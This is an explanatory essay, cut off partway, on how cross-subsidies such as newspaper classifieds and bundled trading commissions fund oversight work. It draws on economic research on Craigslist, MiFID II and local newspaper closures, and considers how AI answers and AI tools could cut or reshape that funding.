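# Accountability institutions funded by cross-subsidies, and how AI could cut their funding

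## Cross-subsidies and how they come apart

In a cross-subsidy, one activity covers costs that another does not earn back. Cross-subsidies fund much oversight, meaning work that finds or deters error, abuse or fraud and benefits many people who do not pay for it. Classified advertisements helped to pay for newspaper investigations. Large accounting firms sell tax advice and consulting alongside their audits of company accounts. Software companies pay engineers who spend part of the week repairing open-source code, which anyone may use for free, and universities pay the scientists who check one another's papers. The paying activity is the business, payroll or audience that keeps the oversight going.

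Artificial intelligence matters here because it can cheaply provide many of the services whose revenue funds oversight. People can now ask a chatbot a tax question they would once have taken to an adviser, or a factual question that would once have led them to a website. When revenue from these services falls, the oversight it funds can lose its budget even though nobody decided to end that oversight. The economics of this predates generative AI and comes mostly from work on telephone networks, post offices and newspapers.

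### Why oversight is underpaid

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and the supplier cannot shut out people who have not paid. National defence is the standard case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. Information nearly fits this definition. James Hamilton, a Stanford economist who wrote *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), a study of investigative reporting, told ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that US law allows no copyright in facts. A reporter can spend six months investigating a regulatory agency and see competitors repeat the findings minutes after publication.

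Even if nobody copied its work, an outlet would collect little of what that work is worth, because most of the benefit goes to people who never buy the product. In one of Hamilton's examples, a Los Angeles television station exposed dirty restaurant kitchens, the county began to require posted hygiene grades, and hospital admissions for stomach illness fell. The diners who avoided illness did not pay the station for that benefit. In another, the *News and Observer* in North Carolina reported in 2008 that courts had convicted 580 people of killing someone while on probation in the state between 2000 and 2008. The series cost $216,500. According to Hamilton's interview in the Columbia Journalism Review (*Book aims to pin down economic return on investigative reporting*, 2017), in the first full year of the resulting reforms it produced $287 in net benefits per dollar spent, while 6 percent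 of the state's households paid for the printed paper. A tenth of those benefits would have been enough to nearly double the newsroom.

Estimates like these are based on the generous assumption that the reporting caused the whole policy change. Hamilton's figure for a *Washington Post* series on police shootings, about $150 in benefits per dollar spent, also rests on a single year's fall in deaths from 12 to 4, and counts that small vary by chance. But even at a tenth of Hamilton's estimate, the probation series would have returned almost $29 for each dollar spent, nearly all of it to people who paid the newspaper nothing.

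Deterrence is harder still to charge for, because no event occurs when an official decides not to take a bribe. There is some experimental evidence of deterrence. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan sent some US state legislators letters saying that fact-checkers were at work in their state, and sent others no letter. Those who got letters made more accurate statements afterwards, Hamilton said in the same ProMarket interview. Their constituents benefited but had no occasion to pay for it.

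Suppliers of public goods often fund them by selling something else that they can withhold from people who do not pay. Musicians sell concert seats, universities charge tuition, and for most of the twentieth century newspapers sold advertising space.

### What counts as a cross-subsidy

*Cross-Subsidies* (Brooks, Galle and Maher 2018), a law review article on health insurance and similar schemes, describes a pool of customers in which some pay more than they would outside it so that others can pay less. This is the ordinary meaning of "cross-subsidy". Regulators needed a definition they could use in calculations, and took one from a 1975 article by the economist Gerald Faulhaber on public enterprises that sell several services over one network.

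Faulhaber proposed two tests for cross-subsidy. A service receives a subsidy if its revenue is below its incremental cost, which is the amount the firm would save by no longer providing it. A service is a source of subsidy if its revenue is above its stand-alone cost, which is the cost of providing that service and nothing else. The gap between the two costs is wide because services share the cost of things such as a sorting office or a printing press. A service whose revenue falls in that gap neither gives nor receives a subsidy, even if it contributes very little to the shared costs.

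*Funding Universal Services* (Haller, Jaag and Trinkner, 2019) traces both tests in Swiss postal law and in a 2001 European Commission decision on Deutsche Post. The Commission would find a cross-subsidy only if one service fell short of its incremental cost and another exceeded its stand-alone cost. Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, examined Australia Post's accounts and found no sign that its letter monopoly was paying for services open to competition. In 2013–14 the letters did not even recover their own costs. The tests are easy to get wrong, and Faulhaber wrote *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services* (2005), thirty years after the original article, to correct others' errors in applying it.

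Under the stand-alone test, as the Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Subsidy-Free Pricing* describes it, prices are subsidy-free when no group of customers could get the service for less from another supplier or technology. This matters for oversight because customers who pay more than that have a reason to leave as soon as somebody offers the alternative. Brooks and colleagues accordingly presume that cross-subsidies vanish quickly unless a law or a market failure keeps the payers from leaving. Payers can stay without a legal requirement. Before 2010 no US employer had to offer health insurance, yet most did, and healthy employees went on subsidising sick ones because insurance bought individually was a worse deal.

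Newspapers could hold on to advertisers because printing presses were expensive. Clay Shirky, who taught at New York University and wrote about the internet, argued in *Newspapers and Thinking the Unthinkable* (2009) that Wal-Mart paid for Baghdad bureaus by accident, since it had few other ways to put display advertisements in front of people. In a talk later that year, which Nieman Lab's *Clay Shirky* (2009) transcribes, he added that captive advertisers also had little influence. When Ford threatened to pull its advertising from the *New York Times* over coverage of vehicle rollovers, the paper did not give in. The lack of alternatives brought newspapers money and kept advertisers from steering the reporting. Once the internet gave advertisers alternatives, newspapers lost some of that revenue and some of their independence from advertisers. This is an example of what economists call unbundling,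 in which two activities that a firm used to sell or run together are separated, so that one no longer pays for the other.

Most of the arrangements that support oversight are looser than what Faulhaber had in mind, and they take three main forms. In the first, which describes the newspaper and perhaps the audit firm, several lines of business feed one pool of profit and the owner spends some of it on unprofitable work. In the second, the oversight is free to use and draws an audience, a few of whom later donate or buy something. Wikipedia asks its readers for donations, and some open-source projects sell paid add-ons to people who came for the free documentation. The third involves no sale, and an employee spends some salaried hours on checking that benefits outsiders. The strict tests work badly for the second and third forms, because the oversight has little or no revenue to compare with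 its cost. These are cross-subsidies only in the broad sense given at the start.

### A worked example

A hypothetical newspaper earns 2 million from readers, 4 million from classified advertisements and 4 million from other advertising. It spends 6 million on printing and sales, 2.5 million on routine news and 0.5 million on investigations. The investigations bring in 0.2 million of its revenue through extra copies sold and the advertising that goes with them. Classified revenue then falls by 70 percent, and the newspaper saves 0.8 million by printing fewer pages and employing fewer sales staff.

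| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Classified advertisements | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Other advertising | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Printing and sales | −6.0 | −5.2 |
| Routine news | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Investigations | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Profit or loss | +1.0 | −1.0 |

Before the fall, investigations cost 0.5 and earned 0.2, so they failed the incremental cost test by 0.3. The rest of the paper earned 9.8 and would have cost 8.5 to run without them. Of the 1.3 it earned above this stand-alone cost, 0.3 went to investigations and 1.0 was profit.

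Suppose a printed sheet of nothing but classified advertisements would have cost 5 to produce and deliver. The classifieds brought in 4, so they were not a source of subsidy in Faulhaber's sense, and their advertisers had no cheaper alternative. Now suppose a website can carry the same listings for 0.5. The stand-alone cost is then far below what the advertisers pay, even though neither they nor the newspaper has changed. Craigslist, a website of mostly free local listings, gave American advertisers roughly this alternative.

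Newspapers never earmarked classified revenue for investigations, so when that revenue falls, the publisher loses profit and can look for savings anywhere. The press has to run as long as the paper is printed. Most readers and advertisers pay for routine news, and if each 0.5 cut from sport, weather and council reports drove away 0.6 of revenue, those cuts would deepen the loss. Closing the investigations desk saves 0.5 and loses 0.2 of revenue, an immediate gain of 0.3. The gain was the same in the good years, but the owner could then afford to forgo it for the sake of reputation or pride. The desk is also easy to close quietly. Hamilton reports in CJR that entries to the annual contest of Investigative Reporters and Editors, a US journalists' association, took six months on average to produce, so cancelling an investigation leaves no gap in the next day's paper. The newspaper still loses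 0.7 a year after closing the desk and has to keep cutting.

Real newspapers were more exposed than this one. In the slides *Newspaper economics*, Varian (2010), Google's chief economist, put classifieds at 32 percent of revenue, all editorial work at 14 percent, and production and distribution at 52 percent. Losing 70 percent of classified revenue would cut total revenue by about 22 percent, more than the entire editorial budget, before any savings on paper and sales staff.

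Contest entries, a rough measure of what happened in practice, fell 34.1 percent from 2006–07 to the recession years 2008–09, according to Reason's *Where Did All the Investigative Journalism Go?*, a review of Hamilton's book. Part of that drop may reflect newsrooms short of money entering fewer contests, and the figure does not show whether investigations shrank faster than the rest of the newsroom. Some owners also resist cutting investigations. Hamilton argues that exclusive stories give people a reason to seek out a paper, and a publisher that relies on subscriptions might find that investigations earn more than the 0.2 assumed here.

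### What AI does to the link

AI can act on an arrangement like this in four ways, and several can operate at once.

AI can replace the activity that brings in the money, as the web replaced newspaper classifieds. It can also remove the surplus without taking all of the business, by making the service so cheap and interchangeable that it no longer earns a margin. A hypothetical consulting practice that bills 10 million and costs 7 million to run would lose its whole surplus if competition from AI forced fees down by 30 percent, even if every client stayed.

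AI can divert the audience. An AI answer is a reply from a chatbot or search engine that gives the information without a visit to its source. The source is as useful as before, but it loses a visit in which the reader might have donated, subscribed or seen an advertisement. Something similar can happen in software through vibe coding, in which a person describes the program they want and an AI agent picks and assembles existing packages. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models how this can deprive maintainers, the people who review changes and release new versions, of funding while use of their packages grows. Agents have spread quickly. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (2026) cites estimates that by early 2026 nearly 30 percent of all projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and over 75 percent of new ones had adopted them. Those figures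 don't measure how many visits were lost.

AI can flood overseers with work while their income stays the same. Suppose a volunteer has ten hours a week to read reports of software faults, and each report takes half an hour. If twenty reports arrive and five are real, the volunteer finds all five. If AI tools raise the number of reports to a hundred and still only five are real, the volunteer can read only a fifth of them and will find one real fault on average.

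Lastly, it can make the oversight cheaper. In 2017, Hamilton expected new combinations of data and algorithms to lower the cost of discovering stories. If AI halved the cost of the invented newspaper's investigations, the gap between their cost and their revenue would shrink from 0.3 to 0.05, small enough for a few donors to fill. The saving is limited because investigative work concerns things that somebody wants to keep secret, and a government office can still refuse to hand over its records to a reporter with better software.

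### Four questions for each case

Whether a given oversight function is in danger depends on the balance of these effects, and four questions bring it out.

1. What share of the oversight's cost does the exposed activity meet?
2. How far can AI replace that activity?
3. Who has a duty, or a reason of their own, to keep paying?
4. Does AI make the oversight cheaper or dearer?

In the invented newspaper example, where the web takes the place of AI, classifieds brought in 40 percent of the money in the common pool, and a web substitute took 70 percent of that. Nobody had a duty to keep the investigations going, and nothing made them cheaper. If the law had required somebody to buy investigations every year, as it requires listed companies to buy audits, the same loss of revenue would have made the investigations more expensive or lowered their quality, but some version of them would have continued.

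Tax-funded bodies don't depend on a profitable activity that AI could undercut. For example, a US state auditor, who examines how public agencies spend money, is funded by the legislature or by fees that the agencies must pay. Many economists would prefer to fund public goods through taxes anyway. The standard argument, as Brooks and colleagues set it out, is that a tax distorts people's choices less when it is spread over more people, so taking $100 from one person does twice the harm of taking $50 from each of two. They qualify this by noting that cross-subsidies are hard to see, and that when few people notice one, it is easier to enact and may change their behaviour less than an open tax would. But few people will defend an oversight body's budget if they don't know they are paying for it.

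A state auditor's budget can still shrink, but someone has to propose the cut and vote for it, and the public can find out who did. AI may increase or reduce the auditor's workload, but neither changes the office's income. The danger to that income comes from the legislature, whose programmes the auditor examines.

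## What happened when earlier cross-subsidies ended: Craigslist and European investment research

Economists have measured what followed when two cross-subsidies ended. Craigslist took away much of the classified advertising that helped pay for American newsrooms, and it reached different cities in different years. In January 2018 an EU law stopped investment managers from paying for share research through the commissions on their trades. Each change was close to a natural experiment, in which a change reaches some places or groups and not others, so researchers can estimate its effect by comparing them. The comparison is good for Craigslist but weaker for the EU law, and researchers still disagree about the law's effects.

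### How Craigslist spread

Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2021), in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, report that classifieds brought in 40 percent of US newspapers' advertising revenue in 2000. Advertising brought in $49 billion that year and circulation $11 billion, so classifieds supplied about a third of all revenue, close to the share in Varian's slides. Craigslist started in San Francisco in 1995 and stayed in the Bay Area until 2000. It then expanded to 115 locations by 2005 and 331 by 2008. Nearly all its advertisements were free. The sites carried no news or display advertising, so a new one hurt a newspaper's classified business but left the rest of its market largely unchanged.

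The comparison would mislead if Craigslist had favoured towns where the newspaper was already in trouble, so the researchers tested what predicted the year it arrived. Craigslist came earlier to counties with more people and more internet providers, which together explain 37 percent of the variation in dates. Once the researchers allowed for these two factors, the local paper's circulation, staff numbers and use of classifieds did not help to predict the date. It also helps that Craigslist made no great effort to maximise its profits, as a judge found in a 2010 ruling. eBay, which owned a minority stake, had sued the founder, Craig Newmark, for failing to maximise shareholders' returns.

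The study used staff lists for more than 1,500 daily newspapers from Editor & Publisher yearbooks for 1995 to 2010. It compared the change in staff at each newspaper after a Craigslist site opened in its home county with the change at newspapers that had no local site at the time, including the 45 percent that never got one. For example, if newspapers in newly served counties lost three jobs on average while the others lost two, the estimated effect of Craigslist would be the loss of one job. The study also controlled for the growth of local broadband, because readers were moving online in the same years.

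The authors also compared newspapers that depended more on classifieds with those that depended less. They did not have each newspaper's accounts, so they used the yearbooks to see whether it employed a classified advertising manager in 2000. In a subset of 262 newspapers, those with such a manager ran about 35 percent more pages of classifieds than similar newspapers without one. The measure is crude, and newspapers placed in the wrong group would tend to make the gap between the groups look smaller than it was.

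### What newspapers cut

After a local site opened, newspapers cut 1.2 jobs on average, about 6 percent. Papers without a classified manager lost no detectable number, and papers with one accounted for the whole effect. The working paper contains these estimates for the reliant papers, measured against the others and expressed as a share of the average:

| After Craigslist arrived | Change at papers reliant on classifieds |
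|---|---|
| All listed jobs | −14% |
| Advertising managers | −23% |
| News executives and editors | −9% |
| Politics editors | about −24% |
| Sports and entertainment editors | no clear change |
| Copies sold per resident | −4% |

The yearbooks list about 21 positions for an average paper, mostly managers and editors, so these figures probably miss cuts among ordinary reporters. The politics row also rests on small numbers, because the average paper had fewer than one editor with a word such as "politics", "government" or "city" in the job title. Still, the articles followed the same pattern. The authors used a statistical model to sort the opening paragraphs of two million articles by topic, and found that political topics declined at the reliant papers while sport, crime and traffic did not.

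Neither the number of newspapers nor the average number of pages per issue fell measurably. A reader in one of these towns would have received a paper about as long as before, with less local politics in it. This fits the argument that an owner short of money cuts expensive work that readers will not miss the next day. The authors also suggest that political coverage was cut because good political coverage costs more to produce than other kinds.

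The size of the drop in coverage is less certain than its direction. In the working paper, newspapers reliant on classified ads mentioned their state's members of Congress and congressional candidates about 30 percent less than before, relative to other newspapers. *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization* (Butts, 2025) gives an average fall of 12 percent. It was written for Stanford's business school, where Gregory Martin, who co-wrote the study, teaches. An average over all newspapers should be lower than a figure for the most exposed ones. But the working paper's estimates for all newspapers were 10 percent or less and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the later analysis must differ in other ways too. Twelve percent is the safer figure to use.

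The two accounts also differ on national politicians. In their working paper, Djourelova and colleagues found no drop in mentions of the president and party leaders, which they attributed to wire services, which sell the same article to many newspapers. Butts reports similar declines for local, state and national politicians. If Butts is right, wire articles filled less of the gap than the working paper suggested. Djourelova and colleagues kept their main conclusions on staff, political coverage, readership and voting in the version published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025.

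### Readers and voters

People likely to read general news, rather than the classifieds, accounted for the entire decline in circulation after Craigslist arrived. "They weren't subscribing in order to look for used cars," Martin told Butts. The study used surveys from 1999 to 2001, in which about 34 percent of readers said they regularly looked at the classifieds, to work out which kinds of people tended to read each section, and then followed each kind after Craigslist arrived. Newspapers therefore lost some of their readers by cutting politics coverage, just as the invented newspaper lost 0.2 million in revenue by closing its investigations desk.

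Those readers did not appear to get their news elsewhere. In the surveys, they were no more likely to use national papers, television or radio, and web-browsing data showed no rise in visits to a hundred news sites. Both datasets end by 2010, before most people could read news on a phone.

The effects on elections are weaker. Turnout in House elections did not change significantly. Turnout in presidential elections seems to have fallen somewhat where papers had relied on classifieds, but the evidence is only suggestive. Most of the lost readers were older and better educated people who would probably have voted anyway. How people voted changed more clearly. The gap between the Republican shares of the presidential and congressional votes in the same county, a common measure of split-ticket voting, shrank by 13 percent. The probability that an ideologically extreme House candidate stood in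 the general election rose by about 7 percentage points. Candidates' ideology was estimated from who gave them money, and those outside the middle half of the 2000 field counted as extreme.

These voting estimates are only about twice their margins of statistical error, while the jobs estimate is about five times its own, so a change of method could more easily overturn the voting estimates. But their direction makes sense, because voters who know little about a local candidate rely mainly on the party label.

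The study also leaves out losses that affected every newspaper at once. Advertising revenue across the industry fell from $49 billion in 2000 to $26 billion in 2010, and Butts names Google and Facebook, which took display advertising, as the other cause besides Craigslist. A company that owned papers in both kinds of county could also have spread its cuts across all of them, which would make the measured effect too small.

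Some of the revenue that newspapers lost was money that advertisers saved. Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu estimate that buyers of classified advertisements saved $5 billion between 2000 and 2007, according to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*. A landlord who could advertise a flat for free was better off, and had never intended to fund coverage of Congress.

### When the newspaper closed altogether

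Other researchers have tried to estimate the financial cost to a place of losing its newspaper. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing dies in darkness?*, studied the effect on local government borrowing. In the United States, cities, counties and school districts borrow by selling bonds, largely to local investors, who demand a higher return if they think officials are wasteful or if they cannot find out what officials are doing. The study covered 204 closures between 1996 and 2015 in counties that had no more than three daily papers. From three years after a closure, the interest rate on new bonds was 5.5 basis points (0.055 percentage points) higher than it would otherwise have been. The rise was 10.6 basis points for bonds that a government repays from the income of a single project, such as a toll road, because officials can misuse that money more easily.

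The paper estimates the cost at $650,000 per bond issue, which is an average issue of $65 million multiplied by ten basis points and by ten years. The same calculation with the 5.5 basis points it found for bonds in general gives about $360,000.

To check whether declining local economies explained both the closures and the higher borrowing costs, Gao and colleagues paired each county that lost a newspaper with a neighbour of similar population that had its own. Borrowing rates still rose by 7.3 basis points more where the paper had closed. In counties with many newspapers, losing one made no significant difference. Gao and colleagues also found more direct signs of looser management after closures. Government wages rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of all wages in the county, or $1.4 million in the median county, and officials more often sold bonds through private negotiation, which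 usually costs more than an open auction.

The city of Bell, near Los Angeles, lost its local paper in the late 1990s. In 2010, *Los Angeles Times* reporters found that the town manager, who had started on $72,000 in 1993, was earning $787,637. Bell had about 37,000 people and a median household income of about $30,000. Prosecutors then charged eight officials with stealing $5.5 million of public money. One case cannot show that a local paper would have caught the problem sooner, but a reporter at council meetings would probably have noticed a pay rise that large.

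The campaign group Rebuild Local News scaled these results up in *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs*, which applies an average premium of 8.6 basis points to government borrowing in places without local news. The $1.1 billion total is based on the assumption that counties that have long had no paper pay the same premium as those that have just lost one. Gao and colleagues did not test this.

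Companies also seem to behave worse when a local paper closes. In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) studied 26,450 violations, on matters such as workplace safety and pollution, that 44 federal agencies penalised between 2000 and 2017. At the offices, factories and shops of listed companies, violations rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent in the three years after a closure. The rise came mostly in counties that had only one paper, and at companies prominent enough for a paper to write about. These figures can't include undetected violations, so if closures also made violations harder to detect, the true increase was larger.

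Local papers were far from perfect watchdogs of companies that advertised with them or employed their readers. Heese and colleagues cite earlier research that found papers slanted their coverage in favour of local firms. The increase in violations after papers closed is relative to the level under this imperfect scrutiny.

Both teams also used the arrival of Craigslist to identify closures unrelated to the local economy. Gao and colleagues calculated that Craigslist's arrival raised the probability of a closure by about ten percentage points, but Djourelova and colleagues found that it had no effect on the number of papers. The results may differ partly because Gao and colleagues followed papers for five more years and counted a paper as closed if it cut back to fewer than four issues a week. Of the 296 papers that dropped out of their data, 152 had cut back in this way and 68 had shut or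 been absorbed by a rival.

The method also depends on the assumption that Craigslist affected bond rates and corporate violations only through newspaper closures. But Craigslist weakened political coverage at papers that survived, so some of the harm attributed to closures may come from that weaker coverage. The estimates may therefore overstate the harm from a closure, but they are still some evidence of the harm from ending the cross-subsidy, because both effects began with the loss of classified revenue.

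### How share research was paid for before 2018

The European case concerns analysts at brokers, the firms that buy and sell shares for investors. Analysts read company accounts, question executives, forecast profits and publish recommendations. Some of this work is oversight, since an analyst may publish information that a company would have kept private. Other investors benefit even if they never read the report.

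Before 2018, brokers generally bundled research with trading and recovered its cost from the commission on each trade. Suppose a manager buys and sells £100 million of shares in a year for a pension fund, through a broker that charges 0.15 percent. The broker receives £150,000. If carrying out the trades costs £50,000, the other £100,000 pays for research and leaves some profit. The savers pay the commission through the pension fund, and the manager's own fee is unaffected. The manager therefore has little reason to ask whether the research is worth £100,000, and some reason to choose brokers for their research even when another broker would charge less to trade.

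The second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, known as MiFID II, required managers to pay for research separately from trading. *Research unbundling and market liquidity* (Fu, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes its purpose as making costs visible, reducing the excessive production of research and saving investors money. Managers could have charged their clients openly for research, but most chose to pay for it out of their own income and then bought less. The paper cites a report by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority that puts the fall in research budgets at 20 to 30 percent.

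### What happened to analysts and share trading

Fu and colleagues followed 1,132 UK companies from 2015 to 2020. Half were on the London Stock Exchange's Main Market, where most large companies list, and half were on AIM, its more lightly regulated market for smaller ones. The average number of analysts covering a Main Market company fell about 12 percent, from 9.1 to 8.0. On AIM, the average rose 6.3 percent from about 1.5, a gain of roughly a tenth of an analyst per company.

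Forecasts of company profits became slightly more accurate on the Main Market and much more accurate on AIM. An earlier comparison of European and American companies by Guo and Mota, summarised by Fu and colleagues, also found that fewer analysts covered companies, particularly large ones, and that those who remained made better forecasts. Brokers could have raised average accuracy just by dropping their weakest analysts, even if the rest worked no harder and forecast no better than before.

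Having fewer analysts might not matter if their reports on large companies repeated one another. Fu and colleagues tested this indirectly by looking at liquidity, which is how easily investors can buy or sell a share without moving its price. Public research should improve liquidity, because investors trade more cautiously when they suspect that others know more than they do. Liquidity worsened on the Main Market, most of all for its smaller companies, and improved on AIM. When a broker stopped covering a company, that company's shares became harder to trade. So at least some of the lost research had been useful to people other than the managers who decided not to pay for it.

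The two markets probably differed because AIM companies still had to pay firms that employ analysts. Every AIM company must retain a Nominated Adviser, a firm that guides it through the market's rules, and 75.6 percent of AIM companies use the same firm as their broker. These firms often publish research on the companies they advise. The EU law stopped investors' commissions from paying for research, but AIM's listing rule still required companies to retain these firms. Fu and colleagues think the close relationship gives the analysts better information. It also gives them a reason to write favorably, because the company they cover is paying their employer. Some analysts also switched to covering smaller companies after demand for research on large ones fell.

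### Why the studies disagree

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, found no material harm to smaller companies. Fu and colleagues list one academic study that found no effect on liquidity and two that found that it got worse.

The findings depend largely on which companies a study groups together. Small companies on the Main Market lost analysts and liquidity, while similar companies on AIM gained both, so a study that averages the two groups could find almost no effect. Comparing small companies with large ones can also show no special harm to small companies, even if every company lost coverage.

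Researchers studying MiFID II also lack a comparison group that the law clearly did not affect. The Craigslist study could compare against hundreds of newspapers in places where Craigslist never opened a site. MiFID II took effect across the whole EU on a single day and covered both Main Market and AIM companies, so comparing the two mainly shows the effect of the adviser rule. American companies make a better control group, but some of the same international managers and brokers work in both markets and may have changed their habits in both. Fu and colleagues' main period also includes 2020, when the pandemic disrupted share trading, although their results held when they used only 2016 to 2019. They also left out companies that joined or left the market during the period, which could include some that left because no analysts followed them.

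Industry opinion was more uniform than the data. In a 2021 survey that Fu and colleagues cite, 70 percent of institutional investors thought the rules had harmed smaller UK companies, and 78 percent wanted an exemption for those companies. These investors had once paid for research out of their clients' commissions.

### Attempts to restore the bundle

Regulators responded to the complaints. In 2021 the EU again allowed managers to combine payments for trading and research when the research covered companies worth less than €1 billion, and legislation in 2024 removed that ceiling. The FCA has let UK managers combine the two payments since August 2024, provided they set a research budget and tell clients what the research costs.

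Few managers have used the permission to bundle again. One likely reason is that a manager who has paid for research since 2018 would have to explain to clients why they should start paying for it again, while a competitor could advertise that it still bears the cost itself. The old arrangement survived partly because clients did not see it, and it became harder to restore once the price of research was visible.

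### What carries over to AI

The two cases differ in who could judge what was lost. Fund managers are professional buyers of research and can tell whether a ninth report on the same company adds anything. When managers had to spend their own money, they dropped some reports that they had accepted only because they were free to them, a waste that pension savers had been paying for. The European reform also cut some research that helped the market to work. The loss of newspaper staff took away reporting that the public valued but had no way to order. A resident of a small town could not buy coverage of the county board separately, and most people who benefit from it would never have thought of doing so.

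When AI cuts the revenue that funds some form of checking, the number of jobs or reports lost can overstate the loss of oversight, because a cross-subsidy can pay for padding, prestige and repetition as well as useful scrutiny. Outcomes for third parties are a better guide. The most informative parts of this research measured such outcomes, including the interest a county pays and how easily investors can sell a share.

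The Craigslist results may understate the harm AI could do to newspapers. Djourelova and colleagues chose Craigslist because it competed for advertisements and offered no news. An AI answer can give readers the news itself, so it can take newspapers' readers as well as their advertising revenue. But AI tools that search records or transcribe meetings might also make reporting cheaper, which Craigslist did not do. The study cannot show how these two effects would balance.

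AI's effects will also be harder to measure with the same confidence. Craigslist took more than a decade to spread across the country, so researchers could compare places that had it with places that didn't yet. A chatbot becomes available in every county on the same day, just as MiFID II took effect in every EU country at once. Researchers can still compare organisations that depend heavily on an exposed source of revenue with others that don't, as Djourelova and colleagues did with newspapers that had a classified-ads manager and those that didn't. But this works only if someone recorded the dependence beforehand, and few organisations publish how much of their checking each line of business pays for.

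The harm may also take years to appear. At papers exposed to Craigslist, job losses grew over the four years after a Craigslist site opened. Gao and colleagues waited three years after each newspaper closure before looking for higher borrowing costs, because municipal bonds trade rarely and their prices adjust slowly. By the time lenders notice that nobody is watching a county's officials, the reporters who used to cover them will probably have found other work.

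## Investigative journalism

Newspapers that lost classified revenue to Craigslist cut political coverage and largely kept sport and crime. Like political coverage, investigative journalism is expensive. It is original reporting on matters of public importance that somebody would rather keep hidden. A reporter may spend months on an investigation before having anything to publish, and some investigations never produce a story.

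### What an investigation costs and returns

Hamilton estimates that the *News and Observer*'s probation series, which cost $216,500, brought North Carolina about $62 million in net benefits in a single year. The estimate is based on the method US agencies use to judge safety rules, which multiplies the number of deaths a policy prevents by a standard value for a life and subtracts the cost of the policy.

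Hamilton studied the probation series and the *Washington Post* series on police shootings because they succeeded. A newsroom cannot tell beforehand which investigations will change a law, so it also pays for ones that change nothing. Even if only one investigation in twenty did as much good as the probation series, and the other nineteen cost the same and did no good, the twenty together would return about $14 in benefits for each dollar spent.

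Hamilton also followed Pat Stith, a reporter at the *News and Observer* whose investigations over 36 years contributed to about thirty changes in state law. Most of those laws were probably worth far less than the probation reforms, but thirty changes in the law for one reporter's salary is still cheap compared with most public spending.

### Why the publisher sees so little of the gain

If every household in North Carolina gained equally from the probation reforms, the 6 percent who paid for the printed paper received about $3.7 million of the $62 million, or 17 times the cost of the series. But the reforms made households safer whether or not they subscribed. Subscribers pay to read the articles, and reading them is worth far less to most people than the reform that followed.

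Advertising may cover very little of an investigation's cost. In 2016 *Mother Jones*, a non-profit US magazine, published Shane Bauer's account of four months working as a guard in a private prison in Louisiana. The magazine's editors, Clara Jeffery and Monika Bauerlein, estimated that the project cost about $350,000 and that banner advertisements on the article brought in about $5,000. Weeks later the Justice Department announced that it would phase out private prisons for federal inmates, a decision the next administration reversed.

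A scoop brings in readers. *Traffic is declining for local newspapers* (Culpepper, 2026) reports that the *Cornell Daily Sun*, a student newspaper, gained a million visits in September 2026 after it broke the story of a lawsuit, an increase of almost 500 percent from August. If every thousand visits earned $15 in advertising, the extra million would have brought in $15,000, which might pay a reporter for three months. Most investigations attract far fewer readers.

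The larger commercial return from investigations comes slowly, as a paper builds a reputation that persuades people to subscribe. A national paper can earn some of that return because readers anywhere can subscribe, but a paper in a small county may already have most of the subscribers it will ever get.

### What pays for investigations now

In the print era, nearly every American city had one major newspaper. The chapter *Saving the News* (2024), from a Cambridge University Press book, argues that a paper with no rival wanted readers of all political views, and that facts appealed to all of them. Scoops therefore made commercial sense, and monopoly profits paid for them.

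Much of the advertising revenue on news sites now comes from routine and service articles, such as weather forecasts, television listings, product reviews and guides to renewing a driving licence. They cost little to write, and search engines can send readers to them for months. Some of those readers sign up for a newsletter, and a few eventually subscribe. The *Cape Coral Breeze*, a Florida weekly, similarly attracts local readers with an annual vote for their favourite businesses, which helped to raise traffic by about 139 percent in August 2026. Ray Eckenrode, the publisher, told Culpepper that the paper sent voters through its homepage so that they would see the news on the way.

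The *New York Times* sells subscriptions to a bundle of news, recipes, crosswords and other products. The bundle also includes the product-review site Wirecutter, which it bought in 2016, and the word game Wordle and the sports site The Athletic, which it bought in 2022. At the end of September 2025 it had about 12.3 million subscribers, of whom about 6.3 million paid for more than one product. In 2024 it earned about $1.8 billion from subscriptions and about $0.5 billion from advertising, whereas newspapers as a whole earned more than four times as much from advertising as from readers in 2000.

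Subscribers who open the New York Times app every morning to play Wordle are less likely to cancel in a month with little news, and that steadier income supports reporting that many of them never read. Nobody outside the company can say how much revenue each part of the subscription brings in, and the news may also subsidize the games, since its reputation helps sell them. Few publishers could copy this, because games and recipes cost about the same to produce for a hundred thousand subscribers as for ten million, and a local paper cannot reach ten million.

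Broadcasters pay for investigations with advertising and with fees from the cable and satellite companies that carry their channels. The Los Angeles restaurant investigation came from a television station. This income depends on people watching scheduled television, and *The Medill Survey 2026* (Edgerly and Franklin, 2026) found that broadcast audiences in the Chicago area had shrunk sharply over three years of surveys. Owners have responded by merging. In the Local News Initiative's *Consolidation City* (2026), the former television producer Terry Heifetz remembers four viable television newsrooms and two print newsrooms in Indianapolis around 2000, before mergers reduced the competition. Edgerly and Franklin were studying the effects of smartphones and social media, and AI answers have had little to do with the decline in audiences so far.

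Most commercial newsrooms still get most of their funding from advertising and subscriptions, which both depend on people visiting their sites. Donors, taxpayers and AI companies also pay for some reporting.

### How many clicks AI answers take

Google began placing AI Overviews above its ordinary search results in the United States in May 2024. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) explains that a language model writes each overview from web pages that the search system retrieves, and links to some of them.

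The best-known figures come from the Pew Research Center's *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which used the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025, including 68,879 distinct Google searches. About 18 percent of searches produced an AI overview. On pages with an overview, users clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits and on a source cited in the overview in 1 percent. On pages without one, they clicked on a search result in 15 percent of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26 percent of pages with an overview and 16 percent of pages without one.

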